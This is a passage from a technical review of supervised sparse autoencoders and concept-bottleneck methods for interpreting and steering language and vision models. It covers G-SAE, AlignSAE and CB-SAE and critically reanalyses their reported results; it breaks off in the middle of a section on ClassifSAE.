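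The local score also penalizes some useful latents. G-SAE's second-best latent for toxicity responds only to swear words, which is enough to recognize much of the toxic text. A dictionary with one latent for toxicity and another for swearing therefore scores lower than one without the second latent, though a researcher might want both. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) criticizes FMS for needing external concept labels. This doesn't matter for slots, which already have labels, but FMS cannot assess a free latent whose concept nobody has named.

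### Detection and leakage in G-SAE

Härle and colleagues compared G-SAE with an SAE trained on the same data without the conditioning loss. The third column of numbers below is FMS@1, and the second is derived from the published local scores.

| Concept and dictionary | Accuracy of best latent | Accuracy of next best latent | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, ordinary SAE | 69% | 69% | 0.26 |
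| Toxicity, G-SAE | 78% | 71% | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style, ordinary SAE | 69% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style, G-SAE | 89% | 72% | 0.57 |
| Privacy (average of 24), ordinary SAE | 71% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Privacy (average of 24), G-SAE | 91% | 72% | 0.62 |

For each of the 26 concepts, the best latent in G-SAE was the slot reserved for that concept. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match a slot's accuracy, and more than 750 for some concepts, such as usernames and phone numbers. For the username "20jey.malov", the ordinary SAE's latents for usernames and email addresses were either both active or both inactive, whereas in G-SAE only the username slot responded. G-SAE still had some overlap between related concepts, such as first and last names.

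The "next best" column shows that the concept also remains elsewhere in the dictionary. With the slot removed, G-SAE's best remaining latent is still right 71–72% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary SAE's best latent. The conditioning loss adds a good detector but doesn't remove the concept from the free latents, and nothing in G-SAE's training discourages this leakage.

The ordinary SAEs were weak baselines. They were trained only on the three small datasets, and when their reconstructions replaced the activations, they scored between 0.57 and 0.81 for how well the model still predicted text, where 1 means no degradation. The public SAE, trained on 8.5 billion tokens, scored 0.99. It also had a higher FMS for toxicity than G-SAE (0.42 compared with 0.37), although it was trained without labels. G-SAE scored clearly higher than the public SAE on Shakespeare and privacy.

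Adding the conditioning loss doubled reconstruction error on the privacy data, from 0.13 to 0.26, and raised it by about a quarter on the toxicity data. However, G-SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better than those of the SAE trained without the loss on two of the three datasets, and equally well on the third. Härle and colleagues conclude from a standard set of SAE tests that the two dictionaries are comparable overall.

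### Steering with G-SAE

To steer the model, Härle and colleagues add the slots' decoder directions to the activation:

$$a' = a + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{c}\gamma_i\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,d_i$$

The ratio scales each direction to the length of the activation, so α = −0.4 subtracts a vector 40% as long as the activation. For a single concept, γ_i is 1. When several concepts change at once, γ_i is the slot's strength f_i to suppress a concept, which avoids suppressing one that is absent, and 1 − f_i to add one. The researchers used α = −0.4 to reduce toxicity and α = 0.2 to make text more Shakespearean. For the 24 privacy concepts they used α = −3, which would be extreme if γ_i did not shrink most of the terms.

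G-SAE was compared with four other steering methods. PreADD and Model Arithmetic combine the model's predictions under different prompts. ICV and DiffVec add a vector computed from labelled examples. Each method's score is the average of two ratings, one from a tool that detects the concept and one from a language model that judges text quality.

| Aim | No steering | Model Arithmetic | PreADD | ICV | DiffVec | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE |
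|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| More Shakespearean | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fewer privacy violations | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

G-SAE comes first or ties for first on every task, but DiffVec nearly matches it on two of the four using only 20 to 192 examples and no dictionary. A researcher who only wants to reduce toxicity therefore gains little from training a dictionary. G-SAE's advantage is larger for privacy, where there are many concepts to control. Härle and colleagues credit the adjustable γ_i for G-SAE's success with toxicity, but by their definition γ_i is always 1 for that task.

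The method also works on larger models. It lowered toxicity by 86–93% in four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B. Reducing toxicity is still a fairly easy kind of control, since many different continuations count as less toxic.

### AlignSAE's five losses

AlignSAE sets the harder goal of making the model state a different, specific fact by activating a slot. Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on biographies of these people and questions about them, then froze it. Each question asks about one of six *relations* between a person and a fact. The dictionary takes the activation at the end of the question as input. It has one slot per relation and 10,000 free latents.

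Training has two stages. The first lasts 100 epochs (passes through the data) and produces an ordinary dictionary. The second lasts 500 epochs and combines five losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Squared difference between activation and reconstruction | 1 |
| Sparsity | Average strength of the free latents | 0.001 |
| Label | A slot for the wrong relation being as strong as the right one | 1 |
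| Decorrelation | Free latents that rise and fall with a slot | 0.01 |
| Answer prediction | Failure to predict the answer's first token from the right slot's strength | 0.5 |

Writing s_r for the strength of the slot for relation r, and r* for the relation in the question, the label loss is

$$L_{label} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{r^*}}}{\sum_{r=1}^{6}e^{s_r}}$$

Suppose the right slot has strength 2 and the other five have strength 0. The loss is −log(e²/(e² + 5)) = −log 0.596, or about 0.52. The loss would be 1.79 if all six slots were at 0, and 0.03 if the right slot were at 5 and the others stayed at 0. Unlike G-SAE's conditioning loss, this loss assumes that exactly one concept is present.

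It also depends only on the differences between slots. Strengths of 3 for the right slot and 1 for the others again give 0.52, so a slot can be active on every question as long as the right one is strongest. AlignSAE's slots may well overlap in this way. Yang and colleagues measured how much more information the most informative slot carries about a relation than the second most informative one, as a share of the total information about that relation. Six slots that were each active only for their own relation would score about 0.93. AlignSAE scored 0.17 and an ordinary SAE scored 0.00.

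The decorrelation loss is meant to stop leakage. With g_j for the strength of free latent j, it is

$$L_{dec} = \sum_{r}\sum_{j}\mathrm{cov}(s_r, g_j)^2$$

where cov is the covariance over a batch of inputs, which is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. The main text of the paper writes the loss with correlations instead, and the two versions behave differently. Suppose a free latent is active on exactly the questions that activate one slot. Splitting it into ten latents, each with a tenth of the strength, would reduce the covariance penalty to a tenth, although together the ten carry the same information. With correlations, the same split would make the penalty ten times as large. A researcher who wants to prevent thinly spread leakage should therefore use correlations. Neither version detects nonlinear relationships.

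The answer-prediction loss encourages each slot to carry information about the fact itself as well as the type of fact. A small network predicts the first token of the answer from the strength of the correct slot. That strength is a single number, which can hardly identify one of 341 universities, and the loss is still 3.4 after training, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% for the correct token.

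### Results on biography questions

The results depend heavily on the layer.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot is strongest, test questions | 24% | 100% |
| Right slot is strongest, new phrasings | 17% | 91% |
| Swap success at the best strength | 4% | 85% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.00007 | 0.074 |

Guessing at random among six slots would give 17% accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure at layer 0 to the fact that early layers mostly process individual tokens, so the end of the question contains little information about which relation the question asks for.

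Reconstruction error is about 1,100 times as high at layer 6. The researchers attribute this to the slot structure, but they are comparing two layers whose activations differ in size and content, and both dictionaries had labels. Measuring how much supervision increases the error would require training dictionaries with and without labels on the same layer.

Another comparison exaggerates the benefit of supervision. Yang and colleagues report that a concept occupies about one latent in AlignSAE but hundreds or thousands in an ordinary SAE. But they define the AlignSAE count over only the six slots, so it cannot exceed six and excludes any leakage into the 10,000 free latents.

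For the swap test, the researchers take a question about one relation and add the direction of another relation's slot:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,d_j$$

The swap succeeds if the model outputs the same person's correct answer for relation j. For a question about one person's birth date, the model output "24, March, 1964". Adding the university slot's direction, scaled by 2, changed the output to "Wesleyan University", the correct university for that person.

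Despite its name, this procedure is steering, not an interchange intervention. It uses no source input, and the strength α comes from a search over twelve values rather than from the model's state on another question. The original relation also stays in the activation. (An appendix describes a different procedure, which sets the original slot to zero and decodes the whole reconstruction.) An interchange intervention would copy all six slot strengths from a question about another relation, and the expected answer would be the base person's value for that relation. This would test whether the slots hold the relation at its natural strength, with no α to tune.

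At layer 6, the success rate was 54% at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. Three passages in the paper's appendix give 94.8% instead of 85%, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is more reliable because it appears in both results tables (as 0.847) and fits the 154 failures in 1,000 swaps reported in the error analysis. It may still be slightly too high if the researchers chose the best strength using the same questions on which they measured the success rate.

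When a swap at high strength fails, the answer is usually still of the right type. For example, the model was asked where Jesse Kian Tate went to college, with ten times the direction for "major" added, and it answered "Geography". That is a major, but Tate studied physical therapy. Across all swaps, the answer had the right type 96% of the time at strength 2 and 87% at strength 10, so larger edits controlled the type less reliably. Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite, based on the failures alone, of which 75% had the right type at strength 2 and 83% at strength 10. A large added vector probably outweighs what the activation contains about the person, since each later layer of GPT-2 rescales the activation to a standard size before using it.

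The strength therefore has to be found by searching on separate validation questions. An answer should count as correct only if it gives the exact fact, because scoring only the answer's type would make a damaging edit look acceptable. The search can start from the slot's average strength on real questions about the target relation. G-SAE's scaling is more convenient when activations vary in length, but it still requires a search. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by training a language model with a built-in concept bottleneck to respond to added concept directions, so that a strength of 1 is enough to activate the concept.

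The evidence on side effects is limited. A language model rated free text from GPT-2 as equally fluent with and without steering, at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated coherence without steering at 1.0, the lowest possible score, so steering could not have lowered that rating.

### Removing one loss at a time

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of AlignSAE at layer 6, each without one of the losses. The table shows each version's best swap success across the strengths they tried.

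| Version | Right slot is strongest, new phrasings | Swap success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| No label loss | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| No answer-prediction loss | 17% | 72% | 100 |

Without the decorrelation loss, the slots still identify the relation in 69% of questions, but they no longer control the answer.

The way the decoder learns can explain this. The label loss depends only on the slots' strengths, so it trains the encoder but not the directions d_r. Only the reconstruction loss trains a slot's direction, fitting it to whatever the other latents leave unexplained when the slot is active. Suppose a question about universities adds a component of size 3 to the activation, and the university slot has strength 2. If no free latent captures that component, the slot's direction must have length 1.5 along it, and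 steering with α = 2 adds the full 3. If free latents already supply 2.7 of the 3, the slot's direction needs a length of only 0.15 along the component, and the same steering adds 0.3.

In this example, a larger α would make up for the short direction. In the actual experiment, no strength up to 1,000 brought swap success above 5%, so the directions must have been wrong as well as short. This is plausible because a slot that accounts for only a small remainder can point in almost any direction.

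G-SAE steers well even though it has no decorrelation loss and its free latents retain the concept. Its scaling corrects for short directions, and reducing toxicity requires much less precision than producing a particular birth date. Decorrelation should therefore matter most when a researcher wants exact control over the model's output.

Without the answer-prediction loss, the slots identified the relation no better than chance, but adding their directions at a strength of 100 still produced the right fact 72% of the time. A slot's direction can therefore be useful even if the slot doesn't detect its relation. The poor detection is surprising because training still included the label loss, and simple linear classifiers can read relations from GPT-2's activations almost perfectly in the researchers' second task. Some slots may have become permanently inactive during training. A slot whose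 input to the ReLU is negative on every question has strength 0 and receives no gradient, so the label loss cannot reactivate it. If this is the cause, initializing the slots better might work as well as adding the answer-prediction loss.

### Two-step questions

The second task uses questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", with 20 relations between 60 people. The prompt states the necessary facts, and GPT-2 has to name the intermediate person and then the final one. The slot for the first relation should be strongest while the model names the intermediate person, and the slot for the second relation should be strongest while it names the final one. This dictionary has 100,000 free latents.

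The correct slot was always the strongest at both steps, but only 7.9% of swaps succeeded at the best strength, around 50. With an ordinary SAE, 1.5–2.7% succeeded, close to the 1.7% expected from naming one of the 60 people at random. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the fact that the edit changes the activation at only one position in one layer, while the model also uses many earlier positions to find the second person.

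They also compared AlignSAE with a linear probe, a classifier trained to read the relation from the activation. The probe was also about 100% accurate, so perfect slot accuracy shows only that the relation is easy to read. To steer with the probe, they subtracted its direction for the original relation and added its direction for the new one. AlignSAE's swaps succeeded more often. This fits the account of decoder learning above, since a slot's direction has to help rebuild the activation, while a probe's direction only has to separate the relations. But both methods had success rates below 8%, which is too low for practical control.

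Checkpoints from GPT-2's own training show the same gap between reading a relation and using it. The right slot was strongest at the first step on 38% of questions at epoch 10 and on 100% at epoch 40. This share levelled off well before GPT-2 could answer new questions correctly, so for part of training the slots tracked relations that the model could not yet use reliably.

### When to add the labels

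Yang and colleagues included a first stage without labels to keep the slots stable, but their own test gives little support for this reason, since accuracy on held-out questions was slightly higher without that stage. The first stage did improve the rest of the dictionary. It lowered the reconstruction and sparsity losses and reduced a measure of redundancy among the free latents from 158 to 5. The researchers also report that it cut the total loss from 3.34 to 1.86, but the separate losses, combined using the published weights, add up to about 1.8 with or without that stage. They do not report how the first stage affected swap success.

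Training in two stages is practical because the first stage can reuse an SAE that someone else has trained. Härle and colleagues trained the public Llama 3 SAE further on a few million tokens, with G-SAE's conditioning loss added. The table shows the scores before and after this training. The last two columns show how well the model still predicts text from the reconstructions.

| Concept | FMS@1 before | FMS@1 after | Prediction score before | Prediction score after |
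|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean style | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Toxicity | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.991 | 0.976 |
| Privacy | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.991 | 0.897 |

The "before" figures are identical to those the paper's appendix gives for the SAE before any label training, although the main text presents the comparison as one between labels used from the start and labels added later. G-SAEs trained from scratch had FMS scores of 0.57, 0.37 and 0.62 on the same three concepts, so neither using labels from the start nor adding them later is consistently better for FMS.

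These before-and-after scores give a better estimate of how much supervision lowers performance than AlignSAE's comparison of layers does. The drop was small for one concept and substantial for 24. Stopping the privacy training after 25 epochs instead of 100 kept the prediction score at 0.950 and still raised FMS to 0.31. Some of the drop may come from the narrow text in the new training data rather than from the labels. Training on the same text without the conditioning loss would separate the two effects.

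A second stage can also use existing latents. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which removes concepts from image generators, first trains an ordinary SAE, then assigns each concept to the latent that already matches it best and strengthens that link with supervised training. This should reduce the risk of inactive slots, because each slot starts as a working latent. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), also for an image generator, instead trains from scratch with reconstruction and a supervised loss together. The supervised loss is contrastive, so it pulls the latent vectors of examples with the same concept together and pushes others apart. Its weight was 0.01 for artistic styles, 0.1 for objects and 1 for combinations of the two, so a weight that suits one kind of concept may be far too high or too low for another.

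Labels can be useful without further training. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled datasets to identify what the latents of already trained SAEs represent. Steering with these latents worked much better than an earlier evaluation had suggested, though not quite as well as asking for the concept in the prompt. It makes sense to try this first and to reserve slots only if no existing latent is good enough.

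### More concepts and shared latents

Reserving slots becomes laborious as the number of concepts grows, because each concept needs labelled examples. Yang and colleagues tested AlignSAE with 91 relations from Freebase, a database of general facts, using up to 90 examples per relation. The right slot was strongest on 98.7% of training questions but only 75.7% of new ones, compared with about 1% for guessing. The two relations with noticeably weaker results had only four and six examples. They do not report a swap success rate for this test, so it shows that detection scales to 91 concepts but not whether control does.

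Reserving one latent per concept is also a poor fit when concepts overlap. Siamese cats and tabbies both have fur and whiskers, so two separate latents would each have to represent these features. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) lets several classes share a latent. Its SAE learns a table M, where the entry M_ic, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly latent i belongs to class c. An image's score for a class is the share of its active latents that belong to that class. If 30 of the 40 latents active on an image of a Siamese cat belong to "Siamese cat", the score for that class is 0.75. The SAE is trained in a single stage to reconstruct the input and raise the correct class's score.

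The table has a fixed total budget shared among the latents, because without a limit every latent could belong to every class and all scores would be perfect. A latent for whiskers can use a large share of the budget, and one for a rare marking very little. The score doesn't require an image to activate all the latents of its class, so images within a class can vary. A researcher can remove a class by deleting just the latents that belong to no other class, whereas deleting a slot that had absorbed shared features would also damage related classes.

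Stępień and colleagues tested this on representations of ImageNet photos from 1,000 classes. The learned table agreed closely with one they estimated afterwards from held-out images, and it could classify images without a separate classifier. For language, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains SAEs with labels that combine a word and its grammatical role, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. These SAEs reconstructed sentence representations well, and their labelled latents usually activated more strongly when the concept was present. Both results concern detection and reconstruction. No published work yet appears to test AlignSAE's combination of slots, decorrelation and exact factual answers on a large language model with natural text.

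*Sparse concept anchoring* reserves directions for concepts even earlier, while the network under study is still learning. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* argues that concepts in a finished network may already be tangled together or split up, and that only a small fraction of them matter for safety, so reserving a few directions could be enough. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, one loss term pulls the activations of a few labelled examples towards directions chosen in advance, and another keeps different concepts apart. The researcher can then suppress a concept temporarily by removing its component from the activation, or permanently by deleting the weights that produce it. In experiments on small autoencoders, this removed the chosen concepts with little effect on unrelated ones. The method would be harder to apply to a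 large language model, because someone would have to choose the concepts before training the model, whereas G-SAE and AlignSAE can be added to an existing one.

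## Adding a concept bottleneck to a dictionary

A concept slot is one latent among thousands, so information about its concept can also reach the reconstruction through other latents. A *concept bottleneck* prevents this by letting information pass only through named units. Kulkarni and colleagues delete the poor latents of a vision SAE and add a bottleneck to the rest. Their Concept Bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE, CVPR 2026) scores clearly higher than the original SAE. Most of the improvement comes from the deletion, and the new units mainly add coverage.

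### Passing information through named units

A concept bottleneck model has two parts, as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) explain in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* The first part computes a score for each of several named concepts. The second part, usually a single linear layer, predicts the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might first score "yellow belly" and "black crown" and then name the species. When both parts train together, the loss has the form given in *Concept frustration* (2026):

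$$L = L_{task}(y,\hat y) + \lambda\, L_{concept}(c,\hat c)$$

where y is the correct answer, c holds the correct concept labels, and ŷ and ĉ are the model's predictions of each. A user who notices a wrong concept score can correct it, and the answer will then depend on the corrected score, because the second part has no other input.

In a dictionary, the bottleneck outputs a reconstructed activation instead of an answer. A full bottleneck would rebuild the activation from named units alone. AlignSAE, G-SAE and CB-SAE are not full bottlenecks, because their decoders also use latents trained without labels.

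Even with a full bottleneck, high accuracy on the final task is weak evidence that the units represent the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) consider units that are random linear combinations of the activation's entries. If the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace and there are at least m such units, a later layer can recover the activation exactly. The classifier then works as well as it would without a bottleneck, although none of the units represents a meaningful concept. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

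Some researchers work in the opposite order and turn a trained SAE into a bottleneck. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal model to name each latent from the images that activate it most. A language model then rates the concepts, and the method drops those with low ratings, such as concepts that describe only the background. *CBM-Bench* (2026) lists several bottlenecks of this kind, with between about 4,700 and 8,200 concepts. These bottlenecks can use concepts that nobody listed in advance, but they are not guaranteed to have a unit for any particular concept.

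### Scoring the latents of a vision SAE

Kulkarni and colleagues started from their SAE with 65,536 latents, which takes its input from CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, uses the same encoder for its visual input, so changing a latent can change LLaVA's answer. They gave each latent two scores.

The *interpretability* score comes from a tool called CLIP-Dissect, which needs a set of images and a list of concept names. CLIP rates how well each image matches each name. The tool then compares these ratings with the latent's strengths on the same images and gives the latent the name that fits best. The score measures how close this fit is.

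To measure *steerability*, the researchers give LLaVA a plain white image and ask it to say in one word what the image shows. Before LLaVA answers, they set the latent to a fixed high strength at every position in the image and decode. The score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the latent's assigned name. A latent named "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher", while one named "file cabinet" produced "fax".

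Only 18.8% of the latents scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, while 19.9% did so on interpretability alone, 25.0% on steerability alone, and 36.3% on neither. In total, 38.7% were above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability. If the two properties were unrelated, 17.0% would be above average in both, which is close to the actual 18.8%. Whether a latent has a clear name is therefore a poor guide to whether it can control the output.

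The average is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, because many latents would fall below it even in a good dictionary. The researchers also tried a steerability threshold of 0.173, the average for CLIP's own neurons, which raised the share of latents that passed both tests to 29.1%.

The share of concepts that matched at least one latent varied greatly between concept lists. It was 96.3% for the 1,197 concepts in Broden, a dataset of visual attributes and objects, but 61.9% for 3,000 common English words and 28.0% for 20,000. The last figure is low partly because many common words, such as "although", do not describe anything visible.

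### Pruning latents and adding units

To build CB-SAE, the researchers add the two scores for each latent, keep the best 30,000 latents and delete the other 35,536. They then add a unit for each concept on the user's list that no retained latent represents. Their main experiments use a list of 4,729 ImageNet-related concepts and end with 32,169 units, of which about 2,170 are new. The original SAE lacked only 1,284 of these concepts, so roughly 900 of the new units seem to restore concepts that the pruning removed.

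Pruning can also make it harder to discover unexpected concepts. CLIP-Dissect can recognize only the concepts on the list it is given, so a latent for any other concept may get a low interpretability score and be deleted. The low-scoring latents also contributed to reconstruction. When the researchers set latents to zero one at a time, removing those with low scores on both measures raised the reconstruction error about four times as much as removing those with high scores on both.

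The new units have an encoder W_c and a decoder V. For an activation a, they compute concept scores c, and the five highest scores contribute to the reconstruction:

$$c = W_c(a-b), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{retained}} f_j\, d_j + V\,\mathrm{top}_5(c)$$

where b is a learned offset from the original SAE. The retained latents stay frozen, and training alternates between three losses:

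| Loss | What it compares | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The activation and its reconstruction | W_c and V |
| Agreement with CLIP | The concept scores and CLIP's ratings | W_c only |
| Cyclic reconstruction | Concept scores recomputed from the reconstruction, and CLIP's ratings | V only |

The second loss takes its targets from a CLIP classifier that rates each image against the concept names. For concept k, let c_k hold the unit's scores on a batch of images and y_k hold CLIP's ratings, both normalized. The loss is

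$$L_{int} = -\sum_k \frac{c_k^3\cdot y_k^3}{\lVert c_k^3\rVert_2\,\lVert y_k^3\rVert_2}$$

where the cubes apply to each entry separately. Cubing gives more weight to images that show the concept clearly, because an entry of 3 becomes 27 while an entry of 1 stays at 1. The restriction to five concepts applies only to the decoder, so the encoder can still recognize many concepts in one image.

The cyclic loss is meant to make the units useful for steering. It passes the reconstruction back through the encoder, which gives ĉ = W_c(â − b), and applies the same formula to ĉ and CLIP's ratings. This trains the decoder to encode concepts in the activation in a form that the encoder can recover. Adding this loss improved steerability by 2.9% and left interpretability about the same.

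Unlike a counterfactual swap loss, the cyclic loss never changes a concept or runs the model that will use the activation. It therefore takes little compute, and the same method can be used for different models. However, a direction that W_c can detect may have little effect on LLaVA. The researchers also built a CB-SAE for UnCLIP, which generates new images from an existing one. Across 1,329 concepts shared by both CB-SAEs, the correlation between steerability in LLaVA and in UnCLIP was only 0.06. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems use different versions and layers of CLIP, but it suggests that researchers need to test steering separately for each model.

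### Where the gains come from

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across UnCLIP and two versions of LLaVA. The steerability figure appears to contain an arithmetic error. For the second version of LLaVA, the two steering tests improved by 7.3% and 6.8%, but the paper gives their average as 14.0%, which is roughly their sum. With the correct average of 7.0%, the overall gain in steerability is about 12.2%. The gain also varies widely between models, from 27.5% for the first version of LLaVA to 2.1% for UnCLIP.

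A breakdown for the first version of LLaVA shows which latents produce the gains. One steering test sets all other latents to zero, and the other leaves them at their values for the white image.

| Latents | Number | Interpretability | Steering, others at zero | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 65,536 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded latents | 35,536 | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
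| Retained latents | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New units | about 2,170 | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | about 32,170 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Pruning alone raises average interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238, which is 93% of the total gain. It also accounts for the whole gain in steering, since the new units lower both steering averages slightly. The averages rise partly because the researchers kept only the latents that did best on the same kinds of scores they later averaged. The retained latents did not change, so anyone with the original SAE could get the same benefit by ignoring the others.

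The new units make up less than 7% of the dictionary, so they could hardly have changed the averages much, and their own scores are better evidence of what they contribute. They steer better than the original SAE's average latent, although they represent concepts that the retained latents lack and that are probably harder to learn. Their high interpretability is less surprising, because training rewards them for matching CLIP's ratings and the interpretability score measures the same kind of match. The researchers evaluated with a larger version of CLIP and several related models, and CB-SAE scored higher than the SAE with all of them. But these models were also trained to match images with text, so they may make some of the same mistakes as CLIP.

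The researchers also trained a bottleneck with no SAE latents, using one unit for every concept on the list. It scored 0.308 for interpretability and 0.238 and 0.232 for steering, beating the original SAE on all three measures. Someone who cares only about listed concepts may not need an SAE. Keeping the latents gives somewhat better steering on average and makes it possible to find concepts outside the list.

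Reconstruction quality fell only slightly. CLIP classified 74.07% of ImageNet photos correctly from the original SAE's reconstructions and 73.78% from CB-SAE's. The choice of pruning score had a larger effect, since pruning by steerability alone lowered accuracy to 70.99%. The paper gives no accuracy for the pruned SAE without the new units, so it is unclear how much accuracy those units restored.

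### Labels generated by another model

Because CLIP supplies CB-SAE's labels, the quality of the new units depends on CLIP. Debole and colleagues compared labels from three models with human labels on images of 3D shapes, celebrity faces and birds. The models included Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, and a version of LLaVA, which answered yes-or-no questions about each concept. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over concepts.

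| Source of labels | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

No model was best on all three datasets. The models may have done poorly on shapes because those images are computer-generated, unlike the photos they were trained on. Despite the poor labels, a bottleneck trained on CLIP's ratings reached an F1 of 0.96 at recognizing the target object among the shapes. The units evidently carried enough information for the task even though they didn't match their names well.

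The kind of error matters as well as the number. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why with a general argument that is easiest to follow for a single linear unit. Suppose the unit predicts w·a and training minimizes its squared error against generated labels ỹ. At the minimum, the average of (w·a − ỹ)a is zero. The error against the true labels y then has a gradient proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y - y)\,a\big]$$

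This is zero if the labelling errors are unrelated to the activation, in which case w is also the best choice for the true labels. If CLIP scores "boat" highly whenever an image contains water, the errors are related to the activation, and the unit also learns to detect water, which more data with the same mistake would not fix.

Random errors do much less harm. If a quarter of all yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two. In a test on artificial images of shapes, units trained on such labels predicted the true concepts with 98% accuracy, compared with 56% for units trained on CLIP's labels. The final classifier was at least 99% accurate in both cases because it could adapt to the faulty units. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule that maps true concepts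 to classes, accuracy was 98% with the random errors and 54% with CLIP's labels.

Kulkarni and colleagues took their agreement loss from the type of bottleneck used in this experiment, so CB-SAE could have the same problem. It is probably less severe in CB-SAE, because ImageNet photos resemble CLIP's training data much more than artificial shapes do. Comparing a sample of the new units with human labels would show how severe it is, but none of CB-SAE's published scores is based on such a comparison.

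### Supervising location as well as presence

*Concept-SAE* gives each concept a presence score and a map of where it appears in the image. A vision-language model decides whether the concept is present, and a segmentation model marks its location. If the concept is absent, the map is set to zero. Training has three stages. First, an encoder learns to predict scores s and maps m that match the labels S and M:

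$$L_{concept} = \lVert S-s\rVert_2^2 + \lVert M-m\rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert W_{merge}\rVert_1$$

The last term encourages each concept to use only a few parts of the activation. The encoder is then frozen while a decoder learns to rebuild the activation from the scores and maps. Finally, 36 free units learn to reconstruct what remains:

$$L_{free} = \lVert a-\hat a_{concept}-\hat a_{free}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert f_{free}\rVert_1$$

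This order discourages leakage, because the free units gain little by repeating what the concept units already reconstruct. It cannot rule leakage out, because a score and a map omit many details of a concept, such as the color of a beard, and the free units have to supply them. The paper calls the two parts orthogonal, but no loss term enforces this.

The researchers tested the method on celebrity faces and ImageNet photos with two image classifiers. For faces, they divided the concept units' reconstruction error on the background by their error on the face. This ratio was 1.40–1.47 in three early layers, compared with 0.98–1.02 for a method that supervises only whether a concept is present. Location labels therefore made the units reconstruct the face more accurately than the background.

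They also edited the scores and fed the reconstruction back into the classifier. They raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men it had classified as women, and lowered them to 0 for women it had classified as men. This corrected many of the errors, so the classifier responds to the edited scores. However, the researchers knew the right answer when they chose the direction of each edit. Editing unrelated concepts in the same images would show whether the effect is specific to these two.

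### Fixing in advance which units are active

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, by El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, removes the encoder altogether. The researchers wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using combinations of known concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback". Each concept has a block of ten units. A block is zero for every prompt without its concept and has the same learned values for every prompt with it. If Y holds these values and X holds the text encoder's representations of the prompts, training minimizes

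$$L = \lVert X - W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)\rVert_2$$

over the decoder W and the entries of Y that the prompts allow to be nonzero.

Since a concept's values never vary between prompts, its block always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. This makes the method equivalent to the least-squares version of Makelov and colleagues' supervised feature dictionary, apart from the subtraction of the mean. It also means that ten units per concept can represent no more than one unit could. El Harzli and colleagues suggest using larger blocks to separate concepts more finely, but this could help only by changing how training proceeds, since the best possible reconstruction would stay the same.

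To change an image, they replaced the block for one concept with the block for another, decoded the result and gave it to the image generator. Swapping brown and blond hair worked in every image they inspected (more than 50), including combinations absent from the training prompts. They note that hair color may be an easy case and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. They also say the method cannot discover new concepts because it has no free latents.

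### Training a classifier on some of the latents

ClassifSAE, which Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, applies the idea to language models. It uses class labels but no concept names. A language model first classifies texts, for example by news topic. A top-k SAE then learns from the activation just before the model gives its answer, while a small classifier learns to predict that answer from a chosen subset of the latents:

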